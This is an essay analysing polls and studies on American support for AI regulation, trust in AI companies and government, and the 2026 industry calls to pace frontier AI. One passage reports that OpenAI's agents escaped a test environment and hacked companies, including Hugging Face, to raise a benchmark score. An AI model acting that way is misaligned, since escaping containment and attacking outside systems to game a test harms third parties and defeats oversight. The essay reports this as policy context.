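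The 80% shows that people can support rules despite a drawback, at least one as vague as slower development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. However, the question was about *maintaining* rules, which may sound safer than adding new ones. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar result from a December 2025 Fox News poll. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Again, pollsters didn't tell voters that caution would put the US behind.

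The polling firm Change Research told 2,702 registered voters that stricter rules might let China take the lead, and a majority still wanted them (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less willing than other voters, though more of them favored the rules than opposed them. In the firm's 2025 survey, which said instead that the rules might make American companies less competitive globally, majorities in every party wanted them. The change could come from the different wording, or from Trump and his allies arguing loudly between the two surveys that regulation would help China. The partisan split fits the AP-NORC results, in which Republicans gave competition with other countries a higher priority and so had more reason to object to rules that threaten it.

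Support can also fall because a question offers a more moderate option, even if the measure hasn't changed. AIPI asked voters twice about an identically worded ban on local data centers. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and by 38% when it was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety and other standards. The same people answered both questions, so about a fifth of voters apparently preferred the ban only to data centers with no AI rules.

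In a conjoint experiment, people weigh several features of a proposal at once, much as they would in judging an actual bill. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of imaginary proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they favored safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than ones that favored innovation.

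Americans' preference for safety is less lopsided when they compare whole proposals than when they answer ordinary polls. In Fox's poll, voters preferred protecting the public by 80% to 19%. The 12-point gap in the comparison of proposals understates the preference, because roughly half the pairs would have had the same aim on both sides, which pulls the average toward 50%. When the aims differed, people chose the safer proposal about 60% of the time. The American figure is probably somewhat higher, since the US was among the countries with the strongest preference for safety, but safety clearly competes with other considerations. Americans also preferred government authority to companies' authority and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

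That last result fits the even split in the Fox poll. But the split may depend on which countries people have in mind. When Gallup asked how the US should develop AI, 42% wanted it to work with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies and 14% alone. Only 19% of Republicans wanted it to work alone. Fox instead asked about regulation, and about "other countries" in general, which would include China. Republicans may object less to working with foreign partners than to foreign influence over American rules.

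### Who should oversee AI?

Most people want somebody to oversee AI, but no institution has majority support as the best one to do it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research institute RAND. Respondents first rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. 78% gave at least a 6, and 48% gave a 10.

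They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above". "None of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of those who chose something else picked one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean distrust of every institution on the list. One result supports their reading. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose one of the named options, as you'd expect if those who chose "none of the above" were less engaged with the subject. The question's wording is a bigger problem, because operating an AI system is different from regulating one. Someone who wants OpenAI to run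 its models under strict federal inspection could reasonably answer "private firms".

In the paper, the people most worried about safety and those most worried about China tend to want different overseers, although many people worry about both. With each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring, the odds that they chose a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, and the odds that they chose private firms fell by about 9%. With each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, the odds of choosing the US government rose by about 14%, and the odds of choosing private firms rose by about 11%.

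Americans choose independent experts more often than any other group when a survey lists them as an option. Navigator Research let people pick up to three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% picked independent experts outside government and the industry. 33% picked a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, 21% picked AI companies, 21% picked an international organization, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. The Future of Life Institute also found that scientific organizations and government regulators ranked ahead of technology companies.

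The experts in such questions have an advantage because they are hypothetical. They have no party and no record to defend, and respondents can imagine whichever experts they like. In practice, a government would almost certainly have to appoint them, pay them and enforce their recommendations.

Opinion is divided when experts aren't on the list. In the Fox poll of December 2025, 28% said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% said state governments, 24% said Congress and 11% said the president. Few voters chose big tech executives in the Tech Oversight Project's polls, but "the technology industry" may also bring to mind engineers, who at least understand the technology. When AIPI offered only two choices, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones.

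People seem to distinguish between an industry's shared rules and each company's own. In the Gallup survey, 54% thought the government should create rules for AI developers, 53% thought companies should create a shared set, and only 16% would let each company write its own.

Americans can want the government to regulate AI and still doubt that it will do so well. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults, and The Next Web (2026) reported that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Fewer, 59%, doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Democrats used to have more confidence in the government on this than Republicans did, but Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that this has reversed. The likely reason is that a Republican now runs the government.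 Democrats still favor regulation more than Republicans do, even though they have less confidence in the government to carry it out.

Neither party has persuaded many people that it would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Rasmussen nevertheless reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats on AI in the same month. It polled likely voters, who are probably more willing to pick a party than the general adult population that AP-NORC polled.

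In Annenberg's survey, 52% of respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI rules, and 15% wanted the states to. That doesn't mean most want preemption, in which federal rules override state laws. In the AIPI poll, 50% would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Only 16% of respondents, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI.

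### Are these opinions shallow?

There are good reasons to suspect that they are. Many people know little about AI policy, survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are shown, and campaign groups paid for several of the polls.

Agreement bias probably inflates the highest figures but can't account for the majorities. In AIPI's June poll, between 82% and 86% agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Support ranged from 59% to 78% on eight questions about federal oversight that used other formats. The topics also differ, so bias doesn't explain the whole gap. Most of those eight questions made people choose between two positions, so a tendency to agree would not have favored either side. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment guards against agreement bias in the same way.

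Campaign groups can also influence results through the order of their questions. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, lists a question on whether people could use AI dangerously, such as for biological and nuclear weapons or blackmail. It next lists a question on whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. People who have just thought about nuclear weapons are likely to say yes. Sponsorship seems to make little difference to results on whether to regulate at all, though, since Navigator, Rasmussen and Annenberg all came within a few points of one another.

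Respondents' low knowledge is a more serious objection, but mostly to the answers about who should be in charge. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, while 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead. Part of that difference may come from how prominently each question offered "not sure". When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A third said they didn't know enough to judge the motives behind the AI industry's own proposals for regulation.

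People who know little can still have settled attitudes. Annenberg interviewed people twice, about four months apart, and measured how closely each person's answers matched on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country, and 0.66 for a fact about people's own behavior, how often they had used AI in the past month. That benchmark is imperfect because people's use of AI can change in four months, but respondents who were making up their opinions on the spot would have scored far lower. Annenberg didn't publish this correlation for its question on regulation.

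In October 2026 Navigator asked respondents to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. AI was chosen by 21%, about as many as chose crime or taxes, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% chose jobs and the economy, and 41% chose health care. The share choosing AI had risen from 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August, the largest increase for any issue in Navigator's polls that year.

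*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), however, reported a September poll in which AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. The sponsor was a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who had just lost a race for Congress in which he was a leading target of the AI industry. Bores had reason to want a higher ranking, which makes the low one more believable. Both polls can be right, because an issue can be among the top five for a fifth of people and still rank behind 12 others.

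People can sincerely want rules even when the issue has low salience, since most voters have real opinions about subjects that never decide their vote. But low salience makes those opinions easy for politicians to ignore. It also gives lawmakers a lot of freedom over what a rule contains, because few voters will check whether a law advertised as providing "independent testing" actually does.

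## Does distrust of AI companies make people support regulation?

Most Americans distrust AI companies and most want more regulation of AI, but that doesn't prove that one opinion causes the other. Some people hold one without the other. In the 2023 poll that Axios reported, 82% of voters distrusted technology executives to regulate AI and 56% supported a federal agency to do it, so at least 26% distrusted the executives without supporting the agency.

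The argument for a causal link is that people who doubt a company will restrain itself want someone else to restrain it. For that to work, a person has to believe four things:

1. AI could do serious harm if nobody restrains the companies.
2. The companies won't restrain themselves.
3. The government, or some other outsider, can restrain them.
4. The benefits of doing so outweigh the costs.

People who distrust AI companies believe the companies won't restrain themselves, but that belief alone doesn't make them support regulation. They may still see no point in a new law if they think AI is harmless or that the government can't regulate it well. Trust in a company is also compatible with support for strict rules, since a person who trusts OpenAI may want to control competitors they consider less careful.

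### Why people may want regulation from a government they distrust

Economists made a general version of this argument in 2010. *Regulation and Distrust*, by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, tried to explain why countries with more distrust also regulate business more heavily. Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of official steps required to open a business. It seems odd that people in distrustful countries would want to give officials more power, since they often know those officials are corrupt.

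In the economists' model, some people are "civic" and others are not. An uncivic person who starts a business harms everyone else, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods. Voters can let anyone open a business or require permission from an official. Officials can't tell which entrepreneurs are harmful, and uncivic officials sell permits for bribes.

Take the worst case, in which everybody is uncivic, including all the officials. Suppose that each business produces goods worth somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and does harm worth 2. (The figure of 2 is only an example. The model requires the harm to be greater than 1.)

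- Without regulation, everyone opens a business. The average output is 0.5 and the harm is 2, so society ends up at 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.
- With regulation, officials make the most money by charging a bribe of 0.5. Only the half of entrepreneurs who would produce more than that can afford to pay. Output per person is 0.375 and the harm is 1, so society ends up at 0.375 − 1 = −0.625.

Every official in this example is a crook, but the bribes still keep half of the harmful businesses out. More generally, if *u* is the share of people who are uncivic and *e* is the harm that each of their businesses does, voters are better off with regulation when

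½ − *u* × *e* < (*u*² / 2) × (¾ − *e*)

The left side is the outcome without regulation and the right side is the outcome with it, omitting a very small term that the economists use to break ties. Aghion and colleagues write that "Government is bad, but business is worse." With a harm of 2, regulation is better once more than about 27% of people are uncivic.

Aghion and colleagues also looked for the pattern in surveys of individuals. People with no confidence in major companies placed themselves about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of how much responsibility the government should take for people's welfare. Having no confidence in civil servants made no clear difference. In formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy could be preferable to a market economy. People who distrusted the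 government were also about 3 points more likely to say this, which the model predicts but most people would not expect. These correlations are mostly small, and Aghion and colleagues say only that their evidence is consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation.

The model is harder to apply to AI. In the model, corrupt officials are useful because the price of a permit keeps some harmful businesses out. But the largest AI developers could pay almost any price, in bribes or lobbying, and they train the AI systems that are probably the most dangerous. A regulator under their influence might keep out small competitors and leave the biggest danger alone. Having a bad regulator rather than none may therefore help less with AI than with small factories. Few voters are likely to reason this far, though, so the theory could still describe what they want.

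### Bullock and colleagues: people who trust AI companies are less keen to slow AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The respondents came from commercial online panels and matched the US population on characteristics such as age, education, income and region.

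The survey measured support for regulation in two ways, both on scales from 1 to 7. Support for slowing AI combined three questions about public campaigns to slow it, government regulation that would slow it, and opposition to such regulation (scored in reverse). Support for bans combined questions about banning AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. The averages were 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans, so the typical respondent leaned slightly toward both.

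The measure of trust in AI companies also combined three questions: how much respondents trusted the companies, whether they thought the creators of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) put safety over profits, and whether they thought AI's creators could control all current and future versions of it. The measure of perceived risk combined responses to four statements, including that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm the respondent personally.

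Bullock and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how strongly one answer is related to another when the other measured characteristics are equal. They ran it first without perceived risk and then with it. The table shows how many standard deviations (SD) support changed for each additional SD of trust or perceived risk.

| One SD more of | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
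|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

An SD of support for slowing AI was 1.56 points on the seven-point scale, so the coefficient of 0.27 amounts to

0.27 × 1.56 ≈ 0.42 points

The standard deviation (SD) of trust in companies was 1.83 points. Two people whose trust differed by that much would differ by less than half a point in their support for slowing AI, and by only about 0.22 points once the regression includes perceived risk. One SD more perceived risk goes with 0.76 points more support, over three times the 0.22-point difference for trust.

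Trust still helps predict support for slowing AI. Age, gender, income, politics and other background characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in that support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

The coefficient for companies may also be too low, because the regression holds trust in the technology constant. People who trust AI companies mostly trust chatbots and robots too. If distrust of OpenAI makes someone distrust ChatGPT, and distrust of ChatGPT makes them want to slow AI down, the regression attributes that effect to distrust of the technology rather than distrust of the company.

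Trust in companies was more closely related to support for slowing AI than to support for banning it. This is surprising, because if distrust made people want tougher controls, you would expect a closer link with bans. A likely explanation is that the bans concerned sentient or superhuman machines, which many people would not want anyone to build, however trustworthy.

The figures for perceived risk may be too high. Agreeing with any of the statements about risks and bans counted as worry about AI or support for a ban, so people who tend to agree with any statement would appear both worried about AI and eager to ban it. The scale for slowing AI included a statement worded the other way, which may partly explain why perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI less strongly.

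### Does perceived risk carry the effect of distrust?

When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their model, the coefficient for trust in companies fell by half for support for slowing AI and disappeared for support for bans. They suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly because it affects how risky people think AI is. For example, someone who doubts that OpenAI is careful might conclude that its products are dangerous and want to slow AI down for that reason.

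The coefficients would be the same if fear of AI caused the distrust. Someone who believes that AI might wipe out humanity has good reason to distrust the people building it. In that case, perceived risk produces both the distrust and the support for slowing AI, and the effect of distrust itself is at most 0.14 SD. If distrust produces the fear, its total effect is the original 0.27 SD. Both could be partly true, and regression on a single survey can't distinguish between them.

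One of the trust questions also partly measures perceived risk. A person who answers that AI's creators can't control all future versions of it is expressing distrust of the companies and describing a risk. Some of the overlap between trust and perceived risk therefore comes from how that question is worded.

People's opinions about regulation could also affect their trust in AI companies. Those who already want AI slowed down may come to distrust companies that keep speeding it up, especially companies that lobby against rules. Aghion and colleagues argue that regulation and trust affect each other. In their model, distrust leads to heavy and corrupt regulation, which creates more distrust because people who expect to live among bribe-takers have less reason to raise honest children.

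Loosening controls doesn't necessarily restore trust either. Former communist countries allowed private business after communism ended, yet between 1990 and 2000 the view that competition is harmful spread more there than in wealthy democracies. Distrust of civil servants also rose. This is weak evidence about AI because so much else changed in those countries, but it is a reason to doubt that causation runs only from distrust to regulation.

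### Lundgren and Tallberg: no sign that distrust increases support

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI. In December 2025, just before their seven-country conjoint experiment, they asked respondents how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that "AI requires regulation". The average answer was 5.28.

When perceived risk, age, education, ideology and other characteristics were equal, people with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher on support for regulation than people with low confidence. The margin of error runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so the difference could be due to chance. But if distrust increased support for regulation, the difference should be negative, and almost all of that range is positive.

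Lundgren and Tallberg's other version of the analysis is even less favorable to the theory. It measures whether people agreed at all that AI requires regulation, rather than using the full scale. The odds of agreeing were about 30% higher among people with high confidence in technology companies, a statistically significant difference. (The standard errors are a safer guide here than the table's significance stars, which don't match the key printed above it.) The paper's main text mentions only that trust has no significant association with support.

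The comparable estimate from Bullock and colleagues is 0.14, rather than 0.27, because it also takes perceived risk into account. The disagreement is smaller on this comparison, but it remains.

The simple correlations help to locate the disagreement. A negative correlation means that one answer tends to fall as the other rises.

| Correlation between | Bullock and colleagues (slowing AI) | Lundgren and Tallberg (AI requires regulation) |
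|---|---|---|
| Trust in companies and perceived risk | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Perceived risk and support | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Trust in companies and support | −0.41 | 0.04 |
| Trust in government and support | −0.28 | 0.06 |

In both surveys, people who distrusted companies were more worried about AI, and to nearly the same degree. The link between worry and support for regulation differed. Worried people were much more likely to want AI slowed down, but only a little more likely to agree that it requires regulation.

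The most likely reason is that the two surveys asked about different things. People who are afraid of AI will probably want less of it, but people can agree that AI requires regulation without being afraid of it. An enthusiast might want clear rules so that more people will use AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's results offer some evidence that many people think this way. Respondents who saw AI as a risk supported regulation most, but those who saw it as an opportunity supported it more than those who saw it as neither. Support was also higher among people who knew more about AI.

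Several other explanations are possible, and the data allow a rough check of some of them.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, answers about whether AI requires regulation varied enough for any link with trust to show. Their standard deviation was 1.63, slightly more than the 1.56 for answers about slowing AI, and age, education and perceived risk all predicted them.

The difference may come from how the surveys measured trust. Bullock and colleagues included views on safety and control, while Lundgren and Tallberg only asked how much confidence people had in technology companies. The two measures had almost the same correlation with perceived risk, so they seem to capture something similar. But the broader wording could still matter, since "technology companies" may make people think of Amazon or Apple instead of OpenAI.

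Careless answers are another possible explanation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, 39% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. People who clicked on the same part of every scale would make trust and support for regulation look positively related, which might explain why the estimates are slightly above zero. Careless answers less convincingly explain the whole disagreement, because random answers should also have weakened the correlation between trust and perceived risk.

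The effects of country and year are harder to check. Lundgren and Tallberg's published regression combines all seven countries, so positive links elsewhere could hide a negative one in the US. Their survey also took place two and a half years later, after AI executives had publicly asked for regulation, which may have made it easier for people who trust the companies to support it.

Finally, distrust may push people in opposite directions. In *Radical Distrust*, Pitlik and Rode (2019) used surveys of up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that people who trust others have more moderate views on government intervention. If distrust leads some people to support strict control and others to oppose any control, its average effect could be near zero even though distrust matters a good deal. They studied trust in other people, not in companies, so their finding is only suggestive for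 AI.

### Trust affects who people want in charge

Trust plays a clearer role in how respondents chose between proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

People's preference for safety over innovation was about four times as strong as their other preferences. They chose government proposals only 3 percentage points more often than proposals from technology firms, and international rules 3 points more often than national ones. When choosing between a government's proposal and a firm's, they picked the government's roughly 52 or 53% of the time. For the workplace, they had no clear preference between governments and firms.

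This is a much weaker rejection of self-regulation than the American polls suggest. In those polls, people judged self-regulation by itself or chose directly between companies and the government. Participants in the experiment could pick a proposal from technology firms because they liked its aim, and many apparently cared more about the rules' purpose than about who wrote them.

People with more confidence in technology companies preferred government rules less strongly, though even they slightly preferred the government. People with more confidence in their government preferred government rules more strongly. This is what you'd expect if people want an outsider to restrain companies they distrust. Lundgren and Tallberg call these comparisons exploratory because they made several at once and had not committed to them in advance. They also did not assign trust at random, so people with different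 levels of trust may differ in other ways.

Together with the survey answers, these results suggest that distrust has more to do with who people think should write AI rules, and how much those rules should slow companies down, than with whether people want any rules. A company's supporters and critics can both call for "regulation" but may have very different laws in mind.

### What difference does trust in government make?

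When Bullock and colleagues' survey simply asked people how much they trusted governments, those who trusted them more were less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers' summary that people with higher trust in government favor regulation therefore needs a qualification.

When the regression controls for trust in companies and in AI, people who trust governments more are slightly more supportive of slowing AI, by 0.09 SD (about 0.14 points) for each SD of trust in governments. The relationship is not positive without these controls, because people who trust governments usually trust companies too (the correlation is 0.68), and people who trust everyone see little reason to slow AI down.

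The larger coefficient of 0.23 comes from a measure that also includes two questions about whether governments have the *power* to regulate AI. Much of that coefficient may therefore reflect people's belief that regulation would work, which the causal argument requires, rather than their trust in officials. Bullock and colleagues warn against reading too much into this measure.

Their averages also resemble the puzzle that Aghion and colleagues set out to explain. On average, respondents trusted governments (3.09 out of 7) even less than companies (3.42), yet they supported government regulation that slows AI down (4.90).

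People who distrust strangers tend to distrust both companies and officials. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, object that Aghion and colleagues pay too little attention to this overlap. Distrust of companies is a reason to want more government intervention, but distrust of officials is a reason to want less. Pitlik and Kouba therefore expected trusting people to want less intervention only if they had less confidence in the government than in companies. Using surveys of more than 100,000 people in 37 countries, they found that the effect of trust on support for intervention depends on confidence in both.

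The economist Pál Czeglédi argues that people have a biased view of what government intervention costs society, so losing trust in companies doesn't have the same effect as gaining trust in government.

Americans don't seem to support AI regulation simply because they trust the government more than AI companies. About two thirds want more regulation, but in the Pew Research Center's February 2026 poll, even more people doubted the government than doubted the companies. These doubts are not directly comparable, because Pew asked about the government's effectiveness and the companies' responsibility, and someone could reasonably prefer an ineffective regulator to an irresponsible company.

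Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and agreement that AI requires regulation. People with high trust scored 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.28, so there could be a small positive effect like the one in the American survey. The two studies' results therefore differ less on trust in government than on trust in companies.

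### What experiments can show

Testing whether distrust causes support for regulation would require changing trust in an AI company among randomly chosen people and seeing whether their views on regulation change too. The closest existing experiment, *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler 2026), is about Facebook. It surveyed 3,986 people in the US, the UK, France and Germany twice. In the second survey, one group read an article about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Another group read a neutral article about an ordinary company, which in the American version was the office supplier Office Depot.

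Reading about the scandal increased support for regulating technology companies in all four countries. On a five-point scale, support rose by 0.32 points in the US and 0.10 in the UK. Culpepper and colleagues had expected no effect in the US, since the big technology companies are based there, but the American effect was significantly larger than the British one. People on the left and right reacted about equally. After reading the article, the share of centrists and conservatives who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% to 50%, and the share of progressives rose from 53% to 63%. These figures cover only people who read about the scandal, so the comparison with the neutral article is better evidence of the scandal article's effect.

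The experiment shows that news of a company's misconduct can increase support for regulation, but not that lower trust causes the increase. The article also told readers about a harm they might suffer and made them angry. Culpepper and colleagues argue that this anger explains much of the effect, but they did not assign anger at random, so this part of their argument has the same weakness as the claim that distrust affects support for regulation through perceived risk. Most people are also more familiar with social media than with advanced AI, and their opinions about the two may respond differently to such news.

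The experimental evidence on AI itself concerns beliefs about harm. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. So beliefs about what AI does can change support for regulation, at least where the environment is concerned. We don't yet know whether distrust of a company changes those beliefs.

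A better experiment would use an invented AI developer, because people already have opinions about OpenAI and Google. Each respondent would read a description of the company in which three facts varied at random:

- whether it had kept or broken earlier safety promises
- whether its new model could do serious damage or only minor damage
- whether the agency that would inspect it had a good or a poor record

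Researchers would then ask how much people trusted the company, how dangerous they thought the model was, and whether they supported inspections, a forced slowdown, or regulation in general. The question about support matters because the two main surveys disagree most about which kind of regulation distrust affects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 1,600 people who read that the company had kept its promises and another 1,600 who read that it had broken them.

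If the broken promises increased support only when the model was dangerous, distrust would matter because it makes a known danger seem worse. If they increased support even for a fairly harmless model, people would be punishing the company or expecting worse from it later. Varying the agency's record would test the rival accounts of trust in government. If the inspectors are bad, Aghion and colleagues' theory implies that broken promises should still increase support for inspections, while Pitlik and Kouba's argument implies that the increase should shrink or vanish.

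## How does the public respond when AI executives ask for regulation?

In 2026 the heads of the largest AI developers asked governments to restrain their companies. Although few people trust these executives, most Americans support the kind of rules they asked for, while suspecting them of asking for selfish reasons.

### What AI leaders and their employees asked for

In June, Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse his company of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

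On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. One of them was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models.

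A week later, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The industry calls its most advanced models the "frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the tools were for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, a much weaker demand than an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) later put the number of signatures at 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (reproduced in thezvi,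 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Amodei (2026) wanted to start sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

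Three rivals backed Dario Amodei within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

On November 30, Amodei outlined a law. The table follows Stanton's (2026) account in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

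| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents |
| Testing | Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models, and the government can block training or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access of an employee to check a company's safety practices |
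| Limit on self-improvement | A much more capable model has to wait before it can help build the next one |
| Pacing | Rules moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry |

The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own memo the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. None of these proposals is a moratorium, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

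### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan obvious regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. He made the same charge in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approvals. He also thinks fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

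The September appeal also raised a question of antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece published in The Patriot Post on September 18, included the charge that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel".

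Politicians of both parties were unimpressed, for different reasons. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes the Republican senator Bernie Moreno complaining to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary" and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna saying that billionaires can't be trusted to keep people safe. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. In the conservative *National Review*, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

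### How people judge the companies' motives

Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry:

| The proposals are ... | Share |
|---|---|
| mainly designed to benefit the companies | 43% |
| equally motivated by the public interest and self-interest | 15% |
| mainly designed to protect the public | 9% |
| not sure, or not enough information | 33% |

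Among people who gave an opinion, about 64% thought the proposals mainly served the companies. That answer came with an explanation that companies could shape rules to favor established firms, which may have encouraged people to choose it. But the answer about protecting the public also came with an explanation, so the wording wasn't obviously slanted.

The same people overwhelmingly supported similar rules, including independent review of the most powerful systems, which only 11% opposed. Even if every one of those opponents also thought that the industry's proposals were self-serving, the two opinions would overlap like this:

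(43 − 11) / 43 ≈ 74%

So at least about three quarters of the people who suspected the companies' motives still supported independent review. By the same reasoning, more than half of them wanted the government to be able to block a risky system, a power Amodei had proposed eight days before the interviews began.

However, when Verasight asked people whether they supported the rules, it didn't say who had proposed them. Some people might change their minds if they learned that a rule came from Anthropic. A survey experiment could test this by attributing the same rule to Amodei, to independent scientists or to no one.

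The interviews took place on June 18 and 19, before the employee letter and the appeals of September and November. The agreement among four rival companies might have made some people less cynical, or it might have looked like the cartel that critics described.

### Warnings from executives and a real incident

The research firm Engagious came closer to testing how people respond to the messenger in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July and August 2026, it ran separate focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show which parts of a message they liked.

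In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Dislike of the three executives probably doesn't fully explain the conservative response, because Musk was popular with Republicans in Pew's 2025 survey. Conservatives may have doubted the warning itself, or Musk's popularity may not have outweighed their dislike of Altman and Amodei.

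In the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed real. The firm called the persuasive effect "sizable".

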